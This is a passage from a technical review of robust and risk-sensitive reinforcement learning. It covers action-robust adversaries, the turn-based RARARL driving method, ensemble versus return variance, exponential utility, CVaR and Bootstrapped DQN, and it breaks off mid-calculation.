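Tessler and colleagues study two kinds of interference with an action. In the first, the *probabilistic action-robust* decision process, the protagonist chooses action $a$ and the adversary chooses action $b$. With probability $\alpha$ the environment executes $b$ instead of $a$. The expected reward is then

$$r(s,a,b) = (1-\alpha)\,r(s,a) + \alpha\,r(s,b)$$

and the transition probabilities split in the same way. No term contains both actions, so the protagonist's best choice of $a$ does not depend on the adversary's choice of $b$. Although the players choose simultaneously, only one of them affects any given step, and the game works like one with turns in which a weighted coin decides whose turn it is. Tessler and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy is optimal here.

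In the *noisy action-robust* version the environment executes the blend $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha b$ at every step, and the optimal policy may have to be random. To see why, suppose there is an obstacle straight ahead, and steering ranges from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right). The car can pass on either side, and its reward is the size of the steering that results. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the reward is $|0.9a + 0.1b|$. If the car always steers hard right, the adversary steers hard left and holds the reward to 0.8. If the car instead picks hard left or hard right with equal probability, its expected reward is 0.9 whatever the adversary does:

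$$\tfrac12(0.9 + 0.1b) + \tfrac12(0.9 - 0.1b) = 0.9$$

Under replacement with the same $\alpha$, the reward would be $0.9|a| + 0.1|b|$. The adversary would steer straight ahead whenever it had control, and the car would earn 0.9 by always steering hard right. The adversary has the same nominal share of control in both processes, but the car benefits from being unpredictable only under blending.

Tessler and colleagues expected replacement to prepare a robot for sudden pushes, and blending to prepare it for a lasting error such as a wrong mass. They trained both kinds of agent with versions of DDPG on MuJoCo tasks. They chose the settings on the Hopper task, training with five random seeds per setting and testing each policy for 100 episodes with changes to the robot's mass and no adversary. Replacement worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15, while blending showed no clear pattern.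 With the chosen settings, both methods beat ordinary DDPG on most of the tasks, even without disturbances. Replacement did worse than ordinary DDPG on the inverted pendulum. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary was too strong for a balancing task, or that the settings chosen on Hopper did not suit the pendulum.

They also tested whether the adversary has to act at all, by having the protagonist alone control the robot during training and using the adversary only to calculate the updates. Most of the improvement remained with blending but not with replacement, so with replacement the protagonist needed to experience the states that an adversary's actions lead to.

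In another experiment, Tessler and colleagues reversed the ratio of updates, giving the adversary more than the protagonist. For replaced actions, the theory predicts the same result whichever player optimises first, but the protagonist performed worse. As they acknowledge, it also received fewer updates in the same training time, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of order from the effect of less training.

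### The learning target for a schedule

The target in ordinary Q-learning uses the best action in the next state. When the protagonist and adversary take turns, the protagonist may have no action to choose in that state, so the target must extend to the protagonist's next decision.

Suppose that step $t$ is the last of the protagonist's $m$ steps. The adversary controls steps $t+1$ to $t+n$, and the protagonist's next decision comes at step $t+n+1$. The return splits at that point:

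$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^n r_{t+n} + \gamma^{n+1} G_{t+n+1}$$

The simulator supplies the rewards. The algorithm replaces the unknown remainder $G_{t+n+1}$ with the best Q-value from the protagonist's target network, $Q_P^*$, which gives the target

$$y_P = r_t + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^{n+1} \max_a Q_P^*(s_{t+n+1}, a)$$

Pan and colleagues give this formula for the protagonist and a corresponding one for the adversary. They had already made the two agents take turns in a 2018 extended abstract, but did not describe any change to the target there.

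The formula assumes that the adversary moves immediately after the protagonist's action. With the schedule (10, 1), that is true only of the last of the ten protagonist steps. After each of the first nine, the protagonist moves again, and the ordinary target applies. Pan and colleagues do not state their discount factor. With the common choice of 0.99, the protagonist's targets are

$$\text{steps 1 to 9:} \quad r_t + 0.99 \max_a Q_P^*(s_{t+1},a)$$

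$$\text{step 10:} \quad r_t + 0.99\, r_{t+1} + 0.9801 \max_a Q_P^*(s_{t+2},a)$$

For example, suppose every uneventful step earns a reward of 1 and the best Q-value at the next decision is 50. The target is 50.5 on each of the first nine steps and about 51.0 on the tenth. If the adversary's move instead causes a crash that ends the run with reward −100, there is no later value to add, so the target for the tenth step is $1 - 99 = -98$. The protagonist learns that it left the car in a position where one hostile move could wreck it.

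The adversary has only one step per cycle, so ten protagonist steps follow each of its moves. With the rewards negated, its target is

$$y_A = -r_t - \sum_{i=1}^{10} 0.99^i\, r_{t+i} + 0.895 \max_b Q_A^*(s_{t+11}, b)$$

where 0.895 is $0.99^{11}$. A push therefore gets credit for a crash that happens several steps later, while the protagonist is trying to recover.

### Rewards from the other player's turn

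Both targets include rewards from the opponent's steps. Yet Pan and colleagues write that each agent's experience "is only visible to itself", and their pseudocode stores each step only in the buffer of the agent that acted. A program that followed this exactly would put the −100 in the adversary's buffer alone, so the protagonist's target for its last move before the crash would lack the penalty. RARL avoids the problem because both players act and receive a reward at every step.

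A small change reconciles the formula with separate buffers. The program can hold back the protagonist's tenth transition until the adversary has moved, then add the discounted reward and record either the next protagonist state or the end of the run. The protagonist still never sees which action the adversary took. Pan and colleagues may have done something like this, since their pseudocode is clearly abbreviated because its stored records omit even the agent's own action, which Q-learning needs. The published description leaves this unclear, so anyone who reimplements the method has to decide how to handle that transition.

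### The position in the cycle

The formal model of a turn-based game requires the state to show whose move comes next. In RARARL, the network's input is the last four camera images of the track, which contain no step counter. The protagonist's input therefore doesn't distinguish step 3, when it has seven more moves to make, from step 10, when the adversary is about to take over.

The best action may differ between those two moments. Suppose that driving close to the wall is worth 50 on any of the first nine steps but −98 on the tenth, when the adversary can push the car into it. Moving away from the wall is worth 45 on any step. A driver that knew its position in the cycle would stay close for nine steps and move away on the tenth. In the terms of *Communicating Zero-Sum Product Stochastic Games* (2017), this is a *periodic* strategy, one that depends on the state and on the position in a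 repeating cycle. A network without the counter learns one value for driving close to the wall. If that view of the track comes up equally often at all ten positions, the value is

$$0.9 \times 50 + 0.1 \times (-98) = 35.2$$

This is less than 45, so the car keeps away from the wall all the time.

This policy is worse than the periodic one in the game, but it is probably better on a real road, because gusts of wind don't arrive on every eleventh step. A policy that had learned to drive less cautiously for nine steps would be relying on a pattern specific to its training. Hiding the counter makes the schedule resemble replaced actions with $\alpha$ of about 0.09.

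The counter may be partly visible, however. If the four images include the effect of the adversary's move, a sudden swerve shows that the move has just happened and that several safe steps follow. The adversary doesn't have this difficulty because, with $n = 1$, it always moves at the same point in the cycle.

### Learning from an opponent that has changed

Because both players keep learning, neither faces the stable environment that ordinary Q-learning assumes. Littman describes training two Q-learners against each other as "not mathematically justified" and warns that they can lock up, meaning both stop improving too early. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that each agent changes the environment for the other, but their modified target accounts only for when the opponent moves, not for changes in its policy.

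The replay buffer makes this harder. Pan and colleagues give the buffer a capacity of 100,000 transitions. If each agent has its own buffer of that size, the protagonist's fills in 110,000 steps of driving and the adversary's in 1.1 million, because the protagonist controls ten of every eleven steps. The adversary can therefore keep learning from pushes against a driver that has long since improved. It may still value a push that used to cause a crash but that the protagonist now corrects easily. RARL has less of this problem because it collects new runs against a frozen opponent for each round of updates.

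### One hostile step in eleven

Pan and colleagues separated the two agents to give the adversary more power. Since a crash usually takes several wrong moves, they wanted an agent to be able to take several steps in a row and put its opponent in a difficult position. But the schedule (10, 1) never gives the adversary two steps in a row. The adversary also chooses from the same nine moves as the protagonist, so it cannot steer the car any harder than the protagonist can.

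The adversary can still build up an attack over several cycles. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash five adversary turns ahead, or 55 steps, retains about 58% of its weight. The adversary can therefore learn a push that only leaves the car at a slightly worse angle, as long as the driver does not fully recover before the next push. An ordinary DQN driver that has never experienced disturbances may well fail to recover, while a driver trained against the adversary has ten moves between pushes to straighten the car.

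Randomly replacing actions rarely produces longer attacks. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary controls a given run of five consecutive steps once in 100,000 cases. A schedule of (50, 5) would keep the adversary's share at one step in eleven but give it five consecutive moves each time. Comparing this schedule with (10, 1) would directly test whether an adversary's usefulness comes from sustained control. Pan and colleagues used only (10, 1), for both the random disturbances and the learned adversary. Their experiments can therefore show how useful a learned adversary is under that schedule, but not whether letting it take several consecutive steps helps.

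### Why the adversary waits

For the first 550,000 steps of training, only the protagonist drives. Pan and colleagues found that if the adversary joined at the start, the protagonist could not earn any reward. An untrained protagonist already crashes often, and if an adversary also pushes it off course, the buffer contains almost no examples of good driving to learn from. The aircraft controllers of Marquis and colleagues had a similar difficulty early in training.

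The length of the warm-up follows from how the protagonist explores. All its actions are random until step 10,000, and the share of random actions then falls steadily to 2% by step 500,000. Pan and colleagues then allow another 50,000 steps for learning to settle. If the adversary had joined halfway through that decline, about half of the protagonist's actions would still have been random, and it would have been hard to tell the adversary's actions from the protagonist's mistakes.

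The warm-up also gives the protagonist a long head start. The adversary has no driving experience at step 550,000, and it gains only one transition in every eleven steps after that, or about 9,000 in the next 100,000. Its early moves are therefore likely to be poorly chosen, which gives the protagonist time to adapt before they become dangerous. But the pseudocode has a single exploration rate for both agents. If the adversary does share it, only 2% of its moves are random from its first turn, before it has learned which moves do damage, so it depends mainly on disagreement among its Q-value estimates to lead it to new moves.

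## Two kinds of variance: uncertain outcomes and uncertain estimates

Pan and colleagues call the variance among their Q-value estimates a measure of risk. Most people would call a lap risky if the car might hit the wall, even if the driver knew the exact odds. Disagreement among the estimates is a sign that the odds are poorly known, and it can be large when there is little danger or zero when there is a lot.

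*Return variance* is the variance of the return $G$ that follows action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\mathrm{Var}[G \mid s,a] = \mathbb{E}\left[(G - Q(s,a))^2 \mid s,a\right]$$

It comes from chance, such as gusts of wind or random choices by either player. *Ensemble variance* is the variance of $k$ estimates of the same Q-value, each trained on a different sample of the data:

$$\mathrm{Var}_k[Q(s,a)] = \frac1k \sum_{i=1}^k \left(Q^i(s,a) - \bar Q(s,a)\right)^2$$

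where $\bar Q$ is their mean. It is meant to capture uncertainty that more data would remove. Researchers call this *epistemic* uncertainty, and they call the uncertainty due to chance *aleatoric*.

### A fair gamble

Consider a gamble that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. Its expected return is 1 and its return variance is

$$\tfrac12(0-1)^2 + \tfrac12(2-1)^2 = 1$$

Practice does not change this. If each estimate in an ensemble is the average payoff from its own $N$ plays, the estimates vary around 1 with variance $1/N$, because the sum of $N$ independent payoffs has variance $N$ and dividing the sum by $N$ divides its variance by $N^2$. The variance is still about $1/N$ if the estimates come from resamples of one shared set of plays.

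| Plays | Return variance | Variance among estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | about 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 | about 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1 | about 0.0001 |

If an agent subtracts ensemble variance from the expected return, with a risk weight of 1, it values the gamble at about 0.9 after ten plays and at almost exactly 1 after ten thousand, by which point it treats the gamble like a guaranteed payment of 1. If it subtracts the true return variance instead, it values the gamble at 0 however long it plays.

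Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point with a coin. As equal numbers of heads and tails accumulate, beliefs about the probability of heads concentrate around one half, while a learned distribution of outcomes stays split between heads and tails. They warn that confusing the two can lead to arbitrarily poor decisions. Osband had already separated risk from uncertainty in a 2016 workshop paper, whose title also mentions "the dangers of dropout". Dropout randomly switches off parts of a neural network, and some researchers interpret the resulting spread of predictions as epistemic uncertainty. Osband and colleagues prove that, at a fixed dropout rate, duplicating every data point leaves this spread unchanged, so it doesn't reflect how much evidence has accumulated.

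### The crash that has not happened yet

The bold policy from the first section earns 11 on 99 laps out of 100 and −89 on the other. Its expected return is 10, and its return variance is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 100^2 = 99$. The probability that 50 laps include no crash is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

In that case every recorded lap earned 11. Any resample of these laps also averages 11, so an ensemble of simple averages has zero variance, even though every estimate is too high.

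Suppose instead that one of the 50 laps ends in a crash. The average falls to 9 and the variance among resampled averages rises to about 3.9, though about 36% of the resamples don't include the crash. Ensemble variance therefore increases sharply once a rare disaster has happened, but it doesn't help predict the first one.

Neural networks complicate this a little because their estimates start from different random weights and so may disagree about a bend unlike anything in the data. Ensemble variance is a useful warning there, but the bold lap is familiar. Osband and colleagues note that resampling can't account for uncertainty that doesn't come from the observed data. If every observed reward is zero, for example, all the members of an ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere. They add a fixed, random network to each member so that the members' predictions differ where data are missing.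 The members still agree where data are plentiful, so this doesn't reveal the risk of a rare crash on a familiar stretch of road.

The zero comes from the way the ensemble represents uncertainty. A Bayesian driver that initially considered every crash rate from 0 to 1 equally likely would still expect a crash once in 52 laps after 50 clean ones. If it also knew that a crash carries a penalty of 100, its beliefs about the expected return would have a mean of about 9.1 and a variance of about 3.6. It would stay cautious because it knew from the start that crashes are possible and heavily penalized, information that the resampled averages don't include.

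Estimating return variance from the same 50 laps wouldn't help either. Fifty identical returns have a sample variance of zero.

### What the adversary adds to the data

An adversary can make a rare crash easier to observe. If its pushes raise the bold policy's crash rate from 1% to 10%, the chance of seeing no crash in fifty laps is $0.9^{50}$, or about one in 200. The same pushes may not hurt the careful policy, which keeps away from the wall.

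Pan and colleagues argue that when disasters are rare, adversarial sampling estimates their probability more accurately than ordinary sampling does. But with the adversary, the crash rate in the data is 10%, which is the rate in the disturbed game and ten times the rate on an undisturbed track. To recover the original rate, the algorithm would have to correct for the adversary's influence, in this example by counting each crash as a tenth of one. RARARL makes no such correction. It trains the protagonist for the disturbed game, where the higher rate is correct.

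The adversary also lowers the average return, and this effect is separate from the variance penalty. With a crash rate of 10%, the bold policy's expected return falls to 1, compared with 10 for the careful policy, so even an agent with no penalty for risk would choose the careful policy. The variance among estimates is about 18 after 50 laps and 0.18 after 5,000. If both players' policies stopped changing, the penalty would shrink with experience, but the average return would stay low. In training, both policies keep changing, so the estimates may disagree for longer.

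### Measuring both at once

Some methods measure both kinds of uncertainty. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), Depeweg and colleagues split risk into a part due to errors in the learned model and a part due to noise, so that an agent can weigh each separately.

Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from networks that predict a range of possible returns. Suppose two networks fit the data equally well. One predicts that a gamble pays 0 or 2, and the other predicts 1 or 3. Averaging their predictions for each outcome gives 0.5 and 2.5, and the variance of these averages, 1, is the aleatoric part. The two predictions for each outcome differ by 1, so their variance is 0.25, which is the epistemic part. The two parts add up to 1.25, the variance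 of all four predicted values.

This epistemic part can detect disagreement that ensemble variance misses. If the second network instead predicted a guaranteed payoff of 1, both networks would give the same expected return, so the ensemble variance would be zero. Clements and colleagues' measure would still be 0.25, because the networks disagree about the spread of returns.

Their agent subtracts a multiple of the aleatoric standard deviation from an action's value. It uses the epistemic variance to explore, adding larger random noise where the networks disagree. They tested it on a small grid beside a cliff, where each step gives a reward of -1 and reaching the goal gives 10. The route along the ledge has an expected return of 4.8, but the wind there has a 5% chance of blowing the agent off. The safe route always returns 4.

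Over 30 training runs, the risk-averse agents learned to take the safe route, while a risk-neutral version kept to the ledge. A risk-averse agent that used the raw spread of one network's predictions took longer to find the safe route and fell more often, because that spread also contains epistemic uncertainty. The task is tiny, but it clearly separates two roles for disagreement: Pan and colleagues' protagonist penalises it, whereas the agent that distinguishes the two kinds of uncertainty uses it as a reason to try an action.

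### Exponential utility

A variance penalty treats a surprisingly good lap as being as undesirable as a surprisingly bad one. Exponential utility gives more weight to bad outcomes. For a return $R$ and a constant $b > 0$, it is

$$u(R) = \frac{1 - e^{-bR}}{b}$$

The curve flattens as $R$ increases, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. The guaranteed payment with the same expected utility as the uncertain return is

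$$\rho_b(R) = -\frac1b \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-bR}\right]$$

which the literature calls the entropic risk measure. As $b$ approaches 0 it becomes the ordinary expected return, and as $b$ grows without limit it approaches the worst possible outcome.

For small $b$ it also reproduces a variance penalty. Expanding the exponential gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-bR}\right] = 1 - b\,\mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{b^2}{2}\mathbb{E}[R^2] + O(b^3)$$

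Since $\log(1+x) = x - x^2/2 + \dots$, the logarithm is

$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-bR}\right] = -b\,\mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{b^2}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}[R^2] - \mathbb{E}[R]^2\right) + O(b^3)$$

The bracket is the variance. Dividing by $-b$ gives

$$\rho_b(R) = \mathbb{E}[R] - \frac b2 \mathrm{Var}[R] + O(b^2)$$

The logarithm supplies the term $\mathbb{E}[R]^2$ that turns the second moment into a variance. Without it, the expected utility is

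$$\mathbb{E}[u(R)] = \mathbb{E}[R] - \frac b2 \mathbb{E}[R^2] + O(b^2)$$

The exact versions with and without the logarithm rank policies in the same order, but their second-order approximations may not. A guaranteed return of 10 has no variance, but its second moment is 100, so the approximation without the logarithm penalises it for being large.

The approximation is poor for rare disasters, which matter most here, because the variance term barely reflects that all the risk comes from a single very bad outcome. With $b = 0.01$, the bold policy's exact value is 9.30 and the approximation gives 9.51. With $b = 0.1$, the exact value is −43.0 and the approximation gives 5.05.

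In *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019) apply the same exponential utility to epistemic uncertainty. Their agent holds beliefs about which of several models of the environment is true. It calculates the expected return under each model, which averages out chance within that model, and then applies the utility to those expected returns. The researchers argue that this suits autonomous driving because the system is nearly deterministic and most uncertainty comes from lack of information.

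This gives Pan and colleagues' formula a clearer meaning. If the $k$ Q-value estimates stand for $k$ equally credible models, then

$$-\frac1b \log\left(\frac1k \sum_{i=1}^k e^{-bQ^i(s,a)}\right) \approx \bar Q(s,a) - \frac b2 \mathrm{Var}_k[Q(s,a)]$$

which is their protagonist's rule with a risk weight of $\lambda = b/2$. The rule is therefore a reasonable approximation to aversion towards epistemic risk, provided that the ensemble represents the agent's uncertainty well. It also means that $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward doubles, the mean doubles but the variance quadruples, and the same $\lambda$ makes the agent more cautious.

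Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's experiments provide little evidence about how well $b$ controls risk aversion. In a grid world, averaged over about 100 runs, risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically. In an option-pricing task, the agent with $b = 0.001$ was overly cautious, while those with 0.01 and 0.1 behaved much like an ordinary agent. In theory, the reverse should happen, since the smallest $b$ is closest to risk neutrality.

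### An adversary inside the formula

Exponential utility has an exact interpretation as a game, even though its definition mentions no opponent. Let outcome $i$ have probability $p_i$ and return $r_i$. Suppose an imaginary adversary can replace the probabilities $p$ with others, $q$, but pays for the change according to their *relative entropy*,

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

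which is zero if $q = p$ and grows as they move apart. Then

$$-\frac1b \log \sum_i p_i e^{-b r_i} = \min_q \left\{ \sum_i q_i r_i + \frac1b D(q \,\|\, p) \right\}$$

To prove it, write $Z = \sum_i p_i e^{-b r_i}$ and define a particular set of altered probabilities,

$$q_i^* = \frac{p_i e^{-b r_i}}{Z}$$

They sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r_i = \frac1b \log\frac{p_i}{q_i^*} - \frac1b \log Z$$

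Substituting this into the expression in braces cancels $p_i$ and leaves

$$\sum_i q_i r_i + \frac1b D(q \,\|\, p) = -\frac1b \log Z + \frac1b D(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

Relative entropy is never negative, because $\log x \le x - 1$ implies

$$-D(q \,\|\, q^*) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i^*}{q_i} \le \sum_i (q_i^* - q_i) \le 0$$

where the sums run over the outcomes with $q_i > 0$. The minimum is therefore $-\frac1b \log Z$, and the adversary reaches it by choosing $q = q^*$. This completes the proof for finitely many outcomes. The general result is the Donsker–Varadhan formula.

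For the gamble between 0 and 2 with $b = 1$,

$$Z = \tfrac12(1 + e^{-2}) = 0.568, \qquad -\log Z = 0.566$$

The adversary raises the probability of the bad outcome from 0.5 to $0.5/0.568 = 0.881$. The expected return under the altered probabilities is 0.238, and the relative entropy is 0.328. They add up to 0.566, as they should. The variance approximation gives 0.5.

The relative entropy penalty and Morimoto and Doya's penalty for each push both stop the adversary from doing unlimited damage. But an adversary with the relative entropy penalty can only change the probabilities of outcomes that were already possible. If $p_i = 0$, choosing $q_i > 0$ makes the penalty infinite.

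### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the expected return in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. With $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary expected return, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome. For the bold policy with $\alpha = 0.05$, the worst 5% of laps consists of the 1% that crash and another 4% that earn 11, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05} = \frac{0.01 \times (-89) + 0.04 \times 11}{0.05} = -9$$

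The careful policy scores 10, so the choice between two policies with equal averages is now easy.

CVaR has a worst-case form too. As Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain, the adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $1/\alpha$, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \min_q \sum_i q_i r_i \quad \text{with } 0 \le q_i \le \frac{p_i}{\alpha}$$

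Here the adversary is not penalized for changes within the limit. With $\alpha = 0.05$ it can make the crash 20 times as likely, which raises its probability to 0.2. The expected value is then $0.2 \times (-89) + 0.8 \times 11$, which is again −9.

Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (November 2026) gives the conditions under which a risk measure has a worst-case form of this kind. One condition is that an option must not score lower than another if its outcome is never worse. A variance penalty can violate this condition. The gamble between 0 and 2 is never worse than a guaranteed 0, but with a risk weight of 2 it scores $1 - 2 = -1$, so the agent prefers the guaranteed 0. Under exponential utility with the corresponding $b = 4$, the gamble's value is 0.17, and its CVaR is never below 0.

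CVaR is harder to use for sequential decisions, because the agent may later abandon its original plan. Suppose the road is icy with probability one half, and the car's return on ice is −10. On a dry road it can choose between a certain return of 4 and a gamble that returns 3 or 9 with equal probability. An agent with $\alpha = 0.75$ that plans before seeing the road averages over all the icy cases and the worse half of the dry ones. The gamble returns 3 in that half, so the agent plans to take the 4. If it then finds the road dry and applies $\alpha = 0.75$ again, the worst three quarters of the gamble average 5, so it switches to the gamble.

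To follow its original plan, the agent has to use $\alpha = 0.5$ on the dry road. Chow, Tamar and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) by treating the changing risk level as part of the state. Hau and colleagues later found a flaw in it. In a small problem from *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the algorithm calculates a CVaR of 100 for actions whose true CVaR is 0.

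Godbout and Durand traced the failure to how the algorithm assigns risk levels along the possible paths. When the agent's actions depend on those levels, the assignments that the step-by-step calculation requires can conflict with those that determine the CVaR of the whole run. They also constructed a problem in which no single policy of this kind is best for every initial risk level, and recommended training a separate policy for each level of interest.

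With exponential utility, a plan that is optimal at the start remains optimal at later stages. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) cites a 2009 proof by Kupper and Schachermayer that only the expected value and the risk measure derived from exponential utility are relevant, depend solely on the distribution of outcomes, and can be calculated consistently in stages.

### Does RARL optimise the tail?

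Pinto and colleagues present RARL as a way to optimise CVaR. Their objective is the policy's expected return, averaged over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of possible versions of the physics. They argue that an adversary samples from this tail because it seeks out bad runs, and that a larger maximum force corresponds to a smaller $\alpha$.

Their algorithm optimises the expected return of the zero-sum game, and this objective contains no $\alpha$. It would equal CVaR only if the adversary had exactly the powers described above, but RARL's adversary has different powers.

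Suppose a simulated car has no randomness and gets a return of 10 on every lap. Its CVaR is 10 for every $\alpha$, because there is only one outcome to reweight. If an adversary can apply a force that lowers the car's return by 2, the value of the game is 8, which does not equal the CVaR at any $\alpha$.

Pinto and colleagues take the tail over versions of the physics, but this only partly matches the game to CVaR. Suppose the lap earns 8, 9 or 10 under three equally likely levels of friction. The game's value of 8 then equals CVaR with $\alpha = 1/3$ or less. But a stronger adversary that lowers the car's return by 4, from 10 to 6, gives the game a value below anything in the distribution. More force enlarges the set of possible disturbances, whereas a smaller $\alpha$ puts more weight on the worst part of a fixed set. If the distribution instead covered every disturbance the adversary can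 produce, a perfect adversary would always pick the worst one, which corresponds to $\alpha$ approaching 0 whatever the force limit.

The claim is therefore reasonable as informal motivation, but it is false as a description of what RARL optimises. RARL's results with altered mass and friction don't depend on the claim.

The claim does hold for the adversary in *ACReL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021). This adversary multiplies the probabilities of the next states and has a budget $\eta$ for the whole run. If it multiplies a state's probability by $\delta$ and that state occurs, the remaining budget becomes $\eta/\delta$. At the equilibrium of this game, the protagonist maximises CVaR with $\alpha = 1/\eta$.

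On the bold lap, an adversary with a budget of 20 multiplies the probability of a crash by 20. If the crash happens, the budget falls to 1 and the adversary can do nothing more. If it doesn't, the budget rises to about 24.8, because the adversary had made a clean lap less likely. RARL instead keeps the same force limit at every step, however much force the adversary has already used.

The guarantee requires access to the simulator's transition probabilities and the ability to change them. The simulator must also be random, because this adversary has no probabilities to shift in a deterministic one. Godbout and colleagues proved that when a pair of policies is close to equilibrium, the resulting CVaR is correspondingly close to the best possible, and their method matched an established CVaR method in experiments. Their equivalence applies to policies that ignore the remaining budget, so it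 avoids the conflict that Godbout and Durand later found in policies that depend on the risk level.

### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning measures the spread of outcomes directly. For each action, the network predicts the distribution of the return, often as a set of quantiles, instead of a single expected return. The 5% quantile, for example, is the value the return falls below in 5% of cases. To learn it, the algorithm penalises a prediction that is too high 19 times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. The target is the reward plus the discounted distribution predicted for the next state, much as in ordinary Q-learning.

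Once the network has learned the quantiles, the agent can estimate CVaR by averaging the lowest ones. Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach to make agents robust without an adversary. They added CVaR to a distributional policy-gradient method and tested the resulting risk-averse policies in several environments under a range of disturbances. The agent learns to avoid actions with a bad tail in the training environment, which is meant to help it cope better when the environment changes.

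A simple version of this approach trains an ordinary distributional agent and applies CVaR only when choosing actions. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the learned distribution then describes the returns of a different, risk-neutral policy. Training with the risk-averse policy fixes this mismatch, but learning the lowest quantiles gives very little weight to most of the data, since only about one run in 20 belongs to the tail when $\alpha = 0.05$. An agent that learns mainly from its worst runs may also overlook a good strategy it has already found, a problem the paper calls "blindness to success".

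Estimates can also miss rare crashes, even with unlimited data. With 50 quantiles spaced as in Clements and colleagues' method, the lowest one is at $1/51$, or about 2%. The bold policy crashes on only 1% of laps, so all 50 quantiles equal 11, and the network's estimates of the variance and the tail don't reflect the crash at all. The network would need at least 100 quantiles for the lowest one to include it. If an adversary raised the crash rate to 10%, the lowest five of the 50 quantiles would reflect the crash.

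More recent theory has mostly combined such methods with exponential utility, which is easier to calculate in stages. *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (2022) gives distributional algorithms for it with bounds on regret, the total amount lost while learning. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) bounds the number of samples needed when the learner can query a simulator for any state and action. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) extends the theory to learning from a fixed dataset. There the agent can't drive more laps to find out whether a crash is possible, so it has to deal with uncertain estimates as well as uncertain outcomes.

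## How ensemble variance enters the choice of actions

A driver that penalises disagreement needs several estimates of each Q-value at every step. Training and running ten separate networks would take roughly ten times the compute of one. Pan and colleagues reduced this by adapting Bootstrapped DQN, which Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) had introduced in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* to help agents explore.

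### One network with many heads

In Bootstrapped DQN, shared convolutional layers extract features from the video input. Several *heads* use these features, and each computes its own Q-value for every action. With ten heads, training took less than 20% longer than for an ordinary DQN.

Disagreement is informative only if the heads can differ. They start from different random weights, and each one learns from its own target network. They can also learn from different data. When the algorithm stores a transition in the replay buffer, it adds a *mask*, a list of $K$ numbers that set how much weight each of the $K$ heads gives to that transition. *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (2017) writes the loss for a batch of transitions $\tau$ as

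$$L = \sum_\tau \sum_{k=1}^K m_\tau^k \left(Q^k(s,a) - y_\tau^k\right)^2$$

where $m_\tau^k$ is the mask entry for head $k$ and $y_\tau^k$ is that head's own target. An entry of 0 hides the transition from the head for good. If a coin toss sets each entry to 0 or 1, each head learns from about half the data. Poisson draws with mean 1 come closest to the statistical *bootstrap*, which builds a new dataset by drawing from the old one with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all.

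At the start of each episode, the algorithm picks one head at random and follows it to the end. Osband and colleagues showed why keeping the same head matters, using a chain of states in which the agent earns the large reward only by moving right all the way to the far end. If the chosen head happens to overrate that end, the agent keeps moving toward it. With the same network, the agent failed on long chains when it switched to a new random head at every step or followed the majority vote of the heads.

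On 49 Atari games, Bootstrapped DQN reached human performance about 30% sooner than DQN on average, with a similar peak. The masks made little difference to the scores, so Osband and colleagues gave every transition to every head. They suggest the masks mattered little partly because Atari games are deterministic, so each recorded transition shows the only possible outcome of that action in that state. In a regression task with noisy data, they found that training on different samples was essential for meaningful uncertainty estimates. A car whose steering another agent sometimes takes over is closer to the noisy case.

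### The heads and masks in RARARL

In RARARL, each agent has its own network with ten heads. Three shared convolutional layers and a shared dense layer reduce the images to 512 features, and each head is a single layer that turns these features into nine Q-values. Osband and colleagues gave each head its own dense layer, so Pan and colleagues share one more layer across the heads.

With this design every Q-value is a weighted sum of the same features. If $\phi(s)$ is the list of features, with a constant 1 added, and $w_{i,a}$ holds the weights of head $i$ for action $a$, then

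$$Q^i(s,a) = w_{i,a} \cdot \phi(s), \qquad \mathrm{Var}_k[Q(s,a)] = \phi(s)^\top\, \Sigma_a\, \phi(s)$$

where $\Sigma_a$ is the covariance of the weights across heads. The variance depends on the camera image only through the shared features. If the shared layers turn an icy bend and a dry one into the same 512 numbers, the heads disagree equally about both, however little experience the car has of ice.

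Pan and colleagues draw their masks when they update the network, and they describe them in two ways. In the text, a mask has one entry for every head and every transition in the batch. In the pseudocode, it has one entry per head for the whole batch. Each entry is a Poisson draw with mean $q = 0.03$, which comes out as zero about 97% of the time. With ten heads and a batch of 32, the expected number of heads that learn anything from one update is

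$$\text{one entry per transition:} \quad 10\left(1 - e^{-32 \times 0.03}\right) \approx 6.2$$

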